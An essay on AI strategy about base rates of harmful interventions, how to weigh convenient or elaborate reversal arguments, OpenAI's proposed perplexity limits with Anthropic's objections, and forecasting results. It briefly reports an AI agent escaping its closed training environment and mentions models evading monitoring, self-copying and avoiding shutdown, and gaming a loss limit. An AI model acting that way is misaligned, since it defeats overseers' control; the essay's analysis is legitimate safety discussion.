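Evidence on related questions is mixed. Wu and colleagues examined about 60,000 episodes of childhood diarrhoea in 142 villages in Matlab, another rural area. Diarrhoea was 26 per cent more likely among children who drank from shallow wells with very little arsenic than among those whose shallow wells had a lot. The fine sediment that often lies above high-arsenic water probably also keeps sewage out, so some low-arsenic (green) wells may be dirtier than high-arsenic (red) ones. The finding applied only to shallow wells, and few of those in Matlab were low in arsenic.

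Deep wells look better in Matlab, where Goel, Ziade and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 84,000 visits to families and found 17 per cent less childhood diarrhoea in households that used them (*Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh*). They suggest that distance explains the contrast with Barisal, because an earlier study found that people in Matlab walked only about 63 metres to their deep well. Distance may not be the only problem, however, since a randomised experiment by Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues (2021) found that new community deep wells reduced exposure to arsenic but not to faecal contamination (*Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water?*).

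The campaign also had an unplanned effect on parents. Ideas for India's *water quality awareness and behaviour change* reports that mothers in contaminated areas breastfed for longer after the campaign, and that infant health improved. This needn't contradict the Barisal study, whose clearest results were for deaths by ages two and five. Breastfeeding could protect babies until they start to drink the unsafe water, which then harms them.

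The studies disagree most about adults. Buchmann and colleagues found no sign that arsenic had shortened adults' lives, and they found a 27 per cent higher risk of death in households with contaminated wells after the campaign. (In Field, Glennerster and Hussam's 2014 slides, arsenic was still a danger to older household members.) A study that followed adults in Araihazar for two decades found the opposite. *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025), from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that people whose arsenic levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose levels stayed high.

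Buchmann and colleagues had criticised an earlier study in Araihazar because the villages with clean wells were richer. The new study is less open to this objection because it tracks arsenic in each person's urine and adjusts for education and smoking. But the study didn't randomly assign people to switch wells, and those who switched may have taken better care of their health in other ways. It also covers only adults (Columbia Climate School, *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death*, 2025), so it can't show what happened to the children.

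A rough calculation shows how much depends on the harm from arsenic. Lokuge and colleagues, counting only strong evidence, attributed 0.3 per cent of Bangladesh's disease burden to arsenic and between 7.2 and 12.1 per cent to diarrhoea. About a quarter of the population drank water above the national limit. If all of them switched and their diarrhoea rose by 20 per cent, the cost would be 0.36 to 0.6 per cent of the disease burden, which is more than the 0.3 per cent they could gain. If arsenic instead causes 6 per cent of deaths, the gain is at least ten times the cost. With the much larger increase in diarrhoea that the Barisal result implies, the cost rises to between 3.3 and 5.6 per cent and the two sides are close again. (Disease burden and deaths are different units, and a child's death costs more years of life than an old person's, so this shows only how easily the sign can change.)

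The considerations so far all treat "switching" as one action. A family that moves to a clean deep well next door gains on both counts, while one that goes back to a pond may lose more than it gains. In 2004 national policy favoured surface water over groundwater, partly because of an unfounded fear that the deep wells also contained arsenic. In Araihazar, only 29 per cent of contaminated wells were within 100 metres of a deeper, safer one. Krupoff and colleagues report that better placement could have raised this to 74 per cent, and that local politicians had steered wells toward themselves and their allies. Better placement would have helped people regardless of which side is right about arsenic.

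People foresaw the danger from dirty water before anyone measured it, much as METR foresaw the weakness in Anthropic's pledge. The arsenic in the wells was closer to a surprise, and people discovered it only after millions of wells were in use. A two-year trial that counted cases of diarrhoea would not have found it.

### What these rates say about AI

The best comparison group for an AI intervention depends on what people plan to do and what they would do otherwise.

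| Comparison group | How often harm appeared | AI interventions it resembles most |
|---|---|---|
| Established medical practices in randomised trials | About 5 to 10% harmful | A common safety technique that developers can test on many models |
| New medical treatments against established ones | Slightly less than half did worse | A new safety technique meant to replace a good one |
| Studies of development programmes | 5% of results significantly negative | Grants, training courses and other projects of limited scope |
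| Nationwide campaigns, such as the tube wells | No rate available | Laws, export controls, treaties and public advocacy |

The first and third rows give similar figures, but the medical figure is a share of practices, while the development figure is a share of results, several of which may come from one programme. The figure in the second row is much higher because the alternative is a treatment that already works.

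Most disputes in AI strategy belong in the last row, where cases are few and no one has sampled them systematically. A law or treaty changes a whole industry's behaviour once, and nobody can randomly assign half the world's governments to a control group. The outcome that matters may also come decades later or never. In Tennessee, the measured effect went from positive to negative within eight years, and researchers could still find the children and test them. If an AI policy contributes to a catastrophe, researchers may be unable to do a comparable follow-up.

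Competition between AI companies gives AI interventions another way to fail. An AI company may speed up because a competitor has slowed down, whereas teenagers in the control group of a prison-visit trial don't commit more crimes because others went on the tour. If rivals fill the gap that a cautious company leaves, they could push the intervention's effect toward zero, as Stevenson's stabilising forces do, or make it negative if they are less careful than that company.

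The rate of harm in AI could be higher than the measured rates. Programmes usually have to get past a funder, an ethics board and perhaps a small pilot before anyone runs a large trial. Suppose 20 out of 100 proposals are harmful, and these checks stop 15 of the harmful ones and 20 of the others. Then 5 of the 65 programmes that reach a trial are harmful, or about 8 per cent. In a field without such checks, all 100 could go ahead, and the rate would be 20 per cent. Trials also miss harms that researchers don't measure, like the arsenic.

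The true share of useless or harmful programmes could also be lower than these rates, because researchers who study aid and social programmes, like those in medicine, mostly test what people dispute and leave out many routine activities that probably do a little good. Much everyday work on AI, such as fixing a security flaw or correcting a faulty test, may be routine in this sense.

Before considering arguments specific to a project, 5 to 10 per cent is a reasonable first guess at the chance that a narrow AI project will do harm, if its results appear early and people can undo its effects. This is much lower than Karnofsky's near-even odds for work that shifts the balance of power over AI, but he was counting every effect on the long-run future, while the trials count a few outcomes over a few years. The trials can't show how fast the chance of harm rises between a few years and the long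 run. They also don't provide a first guess for a national policy or an international campaign.

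## Reasons to distrust convenient or over-clever reversals

Suppose that 10 per cent of AI interventions are harmful, the upper end of the first guess for narrow projects. Suppose also that people can find a plausible reversal argument against 80 per cent of the harmful interventions and 40 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 interventions, 100 are harmful, and people can find such an argument against 80 of those and 360 of the other 900. An intervention that faces a plausible reversal argument therefore has only about an 18 per cent chance of being harmful (80/440). If people could find plausible arguments against just 5 per cent of the interventions that aren't harmful, there would be 45 false alarms instead of 360, and the chance of harm would be 64 per cent (80/125).

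Even if the argument is identical in both cases, its value as evidence depends on how easily people could have made a similar one about a harmless intervention. In this example, the probability of harm exceeds 50 per cent only if the false-alarm rate is below about 9 per cent. That rate rises with the number of people looking. If each of ten people independently has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of a plausible argument against a good project, the chance that at least one of them will is about 40 per cent.

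Even a weak argument can change a decision if the possible harm is large. Suppose an intervention produces 10 units of benefit if it turns out well and 50 units of harm if it turns out badly. If a weak argument raises the chance of harm from 10 to 18 per cent, the expected value falls from +4 to −0.8. If the possible harm is only 30 units, the expected value at 18 per cent is still +2.8.

These figures apply to someone who can't check the argument and can only judge whether it sounds plausible. Someone who can check the steps should rely on that check instead. But people who work on AI strategy can seldom check every step, and several writers have explained why plausible arguments for wrong conclusions are so common.

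### Conclusions that suit the person who reaches them

In 2016, Gregory Lewis described a warning sign he called suspicious convergence. In his imagined example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is best for that too.

A claim that the same option is best for two different purposes is suspicious, because the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another. With 100 options and two unrelated purposes, the chance that the same option is best for both is 1 per cent. The chance is higher if the purposes are related, but even so, the tennis players with the fastest serves aren't the best players. Bias is therefore often a more likely explanation for such a claim than coincidence. The claim is less suspicious when there are only a few options,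 or when the option is said to be good for both purposes rather than best for both.

Lewis worried mostly about reversals that fail to happen. Someone becomes convinced that the far future matters most, which ought to change a great deal, and then finds new reasons to keep the same job and give to the same charity. On a deliberation ladder, such a person would hurry past any step that implied they should stop what they were doing, then settle on the next step that implied they could continue. An argument that cancels an unwelcome reversal therefore deserves as much suspicion as a convenient reversal.

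Lewis accepted that Oliver could be biased and still be right. Some convergence has a simple explanation, as when a donor supports an animal charity because they want future generations to treat animals well. Lewis thought it more telling when people stopped their inquiry early. For example, some donors defend their usual charity by saying that direct work on the far future is too speculative, but never check whether their own charity's effects on the far future are any less speculative.

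Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote essays in 2008 about clever reasons for breaking moral rules. He argued that evolution has shaped people to believe sincerely that they should take power or break a rule for the good of the group, because ancestors who did so often benefited personally. Their sincerity is therefore poor evidence that the act is right. Suppose breaking a certain rule is for the best in 1 case out of 1,000, and people always recognise those cases but also mistake 1 in 50 of the others for exceptions. Someone convinced that they have found an exception is then right only about 5 per cent of the time.

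Yudkowsky concluded that people should keep some rules, such as the one against killing innocent people, even when breaking them seems right. His evolutionary explanation is speculative, though psychologists have studied the tendency itself in experiments. The advice also covers only a small part of AI strategy. It applies to a researcher who is considering sabotaging a rival for the sake of humanity, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two research programmes that break no rules.

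### Arguments that could support almost anything

In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, examined styles of argument rather than the people who use them. "Galaxy brain" is slang for a long, clever argument whose conclusion common sense rejects. A style of thinking has galaxy-brain resistance if it is hard to abuse in support of something you had already decided for other reasons. Buterin compared this to falsifiability in science, because an argument that could justify any conclusion doesn't support any particular one. In terms of the opening calculation, a style with low resistance has a high rate of false alarms.

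Several of his examples concern AI. One is the argument that superintelligence is inevitable, so there is no point in holding back. Another is the appeal to an enormous future, where the stakes are so large and the feedback so poor that almost any present action can look justified. He also distrusted arguments for gaining power now to do good with it later, since selfish and altruistic people would behave the same way until they had the power. People who join a company to improve it from the inside can also be hard to distinguish from those who just want the job.

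Some of these arguments are harder to abuse when people have to state their assumptions. In the earlier nanotechnology example, building the technology before rivals do was safer only if the chance that they would go ahead was above 63 per cent. Putting that chance at 80 per cent commits someone to a claim that can turn out to be wrong, unlike just saying "they'll build it anyway".

The need for defence could also justify developing nearly any AI capability, since nearly all have some defensive use. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called this need the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned in the same statement that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

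Buterin recommended adopting firm principles that override slick reasoning and avoiding incentives that distort judgment. He advised people who want to make AI safer not to work for a company that speeds up frontier, fully autonomous AI. This rule is hard to rationalize away, but it would have prevented something useful if Joe Carlsmith's work at Anthropic improves how the company's models behave without making them arrive sooner, as one of Wei Dai's commenters believed.

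The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had a more general reason for caution, which he called epistemic learned helplessness. He had read books by writers with eccentric theories of ancient history, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and found each convincing in turn. He concluded that in this field he couldn't judge who was right by how convinced he felt. If false arguments persuade him as often as true ones, being persuaded by one should leave the 10 per cent chance of harm unchanged.

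Alexander thought that people who ignore arguments they can't answer are often being sensible. He said he had never heard a good refutation of the simulation argument (Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation), but had never met anyone who fully lived by it. He didn't want everyone to ignore such arguments, though, because somebody has to take strange ideas seriously and find out which are right. Specialists can take them seriously more safely because they can tell good arguments in their field from bad ones. It is harder to know who has that skill in AI strategy, since nobody has been able to compare many long-run predictions with results.

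### The optimizer's curse

False reversals would be common even if nobody were biased. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upward. They called this the optimizer's curse. If the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will on average be too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

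People who look for the most serious objection to a plan tend to overestimate how serious it is. Suppose an intervention is worth +4, and critics suggest ten side effects that make no difference to its value. If the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 3, the worst of the ten will on average look like a harm of 4.6. The intervention will then appear to be worth −0.6, even though every critic made an honest estimate.

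Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and to move the noisier ones further. If the expected side effect is zero, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = raw estimate × s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the errors. If s is 1 and e is 3, the factor is 1/10. The harm of 4.6 shrinks to about 0.5, and the intervention is worth about +3.5 again. Bostrom's advice to discount new arguments has the same form, and cutting an argument's force by two thirds amounts to assuming that e² is twice as large as s². Nobody has measured either quantity for arguments about AI.

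The curse affects the original plan too. If a funder chose it from ten equally good proposals with errors of the same size, its estimated value is also about 4.6 too high on average. Someone who discounts the objection but not the plan corrects only one of the two overestimates, which makes it easier to carry on as before.

### When distrust is the convenient position

People can also use these warnings to avoid conclusions they dislike, because anyone can call an argument galaxy-brained without finding a mistake in it. A person who never acts on surprising arguments will avoid some disasters, but will also keep doing any harm that only such an argument would reveal.

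In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic to wash their hands in a chlorine solution, because he believed they were carrying something deadly from the dissecting room to women in labour. Many colleagues rejected the idea, which implied that they had been killing their own patients. Deaths among the mothers fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to about 1 per cent in 1848. In the later CAST trial, drugs that suppressed a dangerous sign turned out to kill patients, a possibility that would have struck many doctors as too clever before the trial. Worry about losing control of AI also once seemed eccentric, but by 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for limits on AI progress.

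We can't tell from such examples how often strange arguments are right, because people remember the successes and forget most of the failures. The two medical claims could also be tested quickly, unlike most arguments about AI strategy. Semmelweis could count deaths within months and the CAST investigators within a year, so nobody had to rely on plausibility alone for long.

In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a check on the bias toward leaving things as they are. Despite its name, it is unrelated to sign reversals. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is the best one, or at least better than nearby levels. If they can't, they may simply prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, which many people object to raising by medical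 means but few of them would want to lower.

For example, someone who opposes both slowing AI down and speeding it up has to explain why the present pace is about right, when it depends on chip prices, investors' moods and whatever researchers happened to discover last year. They may have a good answer, such as that people have adapted to the present pace, or that any change would be harmful or risky in itself. The test only shifts the burden of explanation to them, and can't show whether a faster or slower pace would be better.

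Bostrom and Ord added a second version for people who do give such answers. Suppose an investment boom is about to speed up AI, and a government introduces a rule that exactly cancels the effect. Later the boom ends, and keeping the rule would make progress slower than it was at the start. Someone who would still keep it has a reason to favour slower progress now, whether or not a boom is coming, while someone who would repeal it is better justified in thinking the original pace was right.

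### Questions to ask of a reversal

The reasons for distrust and the reasons for taking odd arguments seriously suggest much the same questions.

1. Could someone have made an equally convincing argument if the intervention were good?
2. Who gains if people accept the argument, and has anyone reached the same conclusion against their own interests?
3. Which steps can people check, and what result would count against the argument?
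4. After discounting both for error, is the new harm larger than the benefit it is supposed to outweigh?
5. Would a change in the opposite direction also be bad, and if so, why is the present position the best?
6. Would acting on the argument mean breaking a rule that protects other people, or doing something that nobody can undo?

A bad answer to one of these questions is a reason to investigate further, but doesn't prove that the argument is wrong. The same questions apply to the original case for the intervention, since whoever made it may have had a stake too.

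### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objection

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on AI capabilities, and a senior figure at its main rival objected that the suggested metric could push companies toward a riskier kind of training. Both companies sell AI models, so both had a stake in the outcome.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues for perplexity as a measure. During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction,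 and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

He expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and current ways of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

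Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also said that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of its closed training environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

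凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a measure of general capability, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also easily make their measured loss worse without making the model weaker. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended.

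Both sides' general arguments are easy to make. Any company can say that it would slow down if its rivals did, and Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Anyone can also say of any limit that companies will game it or shift their effort elsewhere. Neither claim is worth much without details. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 and Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 are such details, though Pachocki gave his range as a forecast, not as the proposed limit.

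OpenAI's proposed training limits might have favored OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also shows some suspicious convergence, since Altman and Brockman present human control as the reason both to limit AI and to keep building it.

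Anthropic may have had its own reasons to criticize the yardstick. In September, Karpf had described the company as winning the race, and a common limit restrains the leader more than those catching up. Objecting to the yardstick delays the limit, even if the objection is fair.

Both companies also disclosed information against their own interests. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Anthropic disclosed that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments had contributed to some recent incidents, which it is unlikely to have invented to win an argument.

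The objection can't be just a product of Anthropic's interests, because people outside both companies reached similar conclusions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think slowing AI is urgent. They judged that a simple limit on perplexity would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing down. They also note that Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own idea. Nearly two weeks before Kaplan, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post raised both that problem and the danger of gaming.

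Parts of the dispute can be checked. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A limit on loss would have done little to slow AI in those years. But companies turned to reinforcement learning without any such limit, so a limit would cause only some of what they do after it takes effect.

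Gaming the loss measurement could matter because the margins are small. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. At that pace, a company would cross the whole range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, so it could gain that much time by inflating its measured loss by 0.02. Larsen and colleagues give the comic example of building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so does badly at predicting ordinary text.

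The limit would do net harm only if the extra reinforcement learning added more risk than the limit removed. Kaplan's evidence that reinforcement learning can go wrong doesn't show how much more of it companies would do. Records of how they divide their computing power between the two stages, before and after a limit, would help estimate that. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also mentions Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

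The reversal test is awkward for both companies. If limiting pretraining is bad because it moves effort into reinforcement learning, then encouraging more pretraining might seem good because it would move effort out. Kaplan avoids this conclusion because he doesn't defend the present balance. He wants to keep tracking loss and add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI would have to explain why the first limit should lie ahead of its current models rather than behind them. It answers that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This principle is reasonable, but people could disagree about whether models have already passed the point where such monitoring is possible.

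Neither position requires anyone to break a moral rule. Companies could loosen a badly designed limit later, but they might be unable to undo the release of a model they couldn't control. That is a reason to accept an imperfect limit while working on a better one. Kaplan's objection is best taken as a reason to change the design. Pachocki's wording already allowed for other measurements, so the two scientists disagree less than a dispute between rival companies might suggest. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, so nobody can yet tell whether it would hold back any company, including OpenAI.

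## Experiments on how people judge convenient and elaborate arguments

Lewis and Buterin based their warnings mostly on examples. Psychologists have tested two of the claims behind those warnings: that people are less critical of evidence that suits them, and that a detailed story sounds more likely than a simple one.

### Evidence that fits what people already believe

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to 48 Stanford students, chosen from 151 they had surveyed. Half firmly supported the death penalty and half firmly opposed it. One study concluded that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the psychologists varied which method went with which conclusion. The students read the results, the methods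 and some criticisms, then rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8.

Supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 and the other one −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. After seeing the same mixed evidence, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got very similar ratings. Supporters scored the favourable study 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents scored it 2.8 points lower. The self-reported polarisation also appeared again. But the original design had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved toward the evidence they had read. They add that no replication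 has found polarisation when researchers measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed.

People can call a study poor and still shift their beliefs toward its conclusion. An AI researcher who dismisses a critic's argument as weak may have been influenced by it anyway, and the dismissal is weak evidence of the argument's quality. It may also be partly reasonable to scrutinize opposing studies more closely, since anyone with good grounds for a belief should expect to find more mistakes in studies that contradict it.

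The students had nothing to gain from the death penalty. The experiment tested how they judged evidence that fit their beliefs, whereas Lewis's suspicious convergence also covers conclusions that let people keep a job or a favourite charity. That kind of convenience could have a stronger effect, but this experiment didn't measure it.

### Whether able reasoners are more biased

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because 75 per cent of its users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others. Someone who looked only at the largest number, 223, might think it worked. Other participants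 saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. In each version, half the participants saw the outcomes swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. Answers to the handgun question split along political lines, most widely among the people who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively, for instance by checking the percentages only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

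If this were generally true, it would be bad news for AI strategy, where nearly everyone is good at arguing. But the replications are much less clear. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics affected their answers, but not that the effect was stronger among the numerate. A guest post on Kahan's own site (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. Among 746 Western Europeans who judged data about immigration, the original effect reappeared, but there was no evidence that the most numerate were more polarised. That sample was considerably smaller than planned.

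The strongest evidence against the claim comes from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). It found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large probability sample, in which every American adult has a known chance of being chosen. According to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), the study also took account of criticisms of earlier replications.

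On current evidence, able reasoners are probably about as biased as other people, so a brilliant researcher who argues that their own project is good for the world deserves about as much suspicion as anyone else in that position.

### Why added detail makes a story seem likelier

The probability that two things are both true can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda as 31, outspoken, a philosophy graduate and deeply concerned about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank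 teller.

They went on to try what they described as "increasingly desperate" ways of getting people to notice.

| Version of the question | People | Share who favoured the more detailed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| The first claim adds "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
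| Rate the probability of each | 64 graduate students with statistics training | 36% |

Statistical training helped only when the two claims were easy to compare. When Tversky and Kahneman put them in a list of eight claims, doctoral students in decision science did as badly as beginners. Medical expertise didn't help either. Physicians ranked how likely a patient with a given condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, was to have various symptoms. On average, 91 per cent thought the patient was more likely to have both a typical symptom and a very unusual one than to have the unusual one.

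A forecasting experiment is closer to AI strategy. One group of experts estimated the probability that the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy* reports that the second group's average estimate was higher. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion. The first group may not have thought of a reason for a break. The longer statement supplied one, as a reversal argument does by describing how a well-meant project could end badly.

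Researchers have reproduced the effect many times but disagree about its cause. Some think people make the error because they interpret "probable" or "and" as they would in conversation. Asking how many out of 100 such women would fit each description greatly reduces the error. But misreading can't be the whole explanation. In another test, students could win $25 if their chosen sequence of colours came up in rolls of a die with green and red faces. Among the 125 who played for real money, 65 per cent chose a sequence of six colours over a sequence of five that it contained.

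### A chain of six steps

Suppose a critic says that publishing a new safety technique would do harm. The technique would make companies more confident, so they would release stronger systems sooner, and rivals would hurry to keep up. Researchers would then have less time for other safety problems, some of which they would otherwise have solved, and this loss would outweigh the benefit of the technique. That is six steps. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all of them hold is

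0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

Each step with an 80 per cent chance of being true cuts the probability of the whole story by a fifth, leaving 26 per cent after six steps. The story can still seem likely, because 80 per cent feels close to certain and every step makes the story more coherent.

The critic's conclusion could still be true even if the chain fails, because there may be other routes to it. For example, the technique might also help criminals control AI systems or help a government seize power. With three independent routes, each with a 26 per cent chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is about 60 per cent. If all three begin with the same three steps, the chance falls to about 45 per cent, because a mistake in those steps would make all three fail.

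This arithmetic is also easy to abuse. Someone who dislikes the argument could split each step in two and give every half-step 80 per cent, which lowers the total to 7 per cent without any new evidence. To be consistent, they would have to give each half-step about 89 per cent. The original case for publishing is also a chain, because the technique has to work, companies have to adopt it, and it has to prevent something that other safeguards would have missed.

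### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

People who distrust long arguments and people who rely on them can at least talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

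The sceptics and the worried group read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many of those whose estimates changed didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's case well.

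The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting. A commenter on the EA Forum thought this description unfair. The worried group's summary of its own position began with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right", a point missing from the sceptics' summary of that position. On this view, survival is the outcome that requires many steps. If it depends on six independent things that are each 80 per cent likely, its probability is about 26 per cent. The two sides therefore can't settle the question by counting steps until they agree on what would happen by default, which was much of what they disagreed about.

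The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap between their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Most of those questions are still open, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored part of a larger tournament it ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Of that tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and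 experts 24.6 per cent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

This doesn't show that the worried group is right. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to how worried people were about long-term risks.

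AI forecasts have repeatedly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had been the furthest off, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

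By spring 2026, forecasters had raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 panellists estimated the effect of AI by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The panellists were mostly different people from those in 2023 and answered a different question, so the comparison is loose. Still, the increase fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that demonstrations would move them more than theory.

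People who agree that AI is important still disagree about how likely it is to cause disaster. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* described forecasts of catastrophic risk as varying "wildly", from experts' 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 to Amodei's 25 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades.

### Arguments that cost nothing to make

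A chatbot can now write a detailed argument against a project in seconds, while a critic once needed days. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well chatbots persuade people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues.

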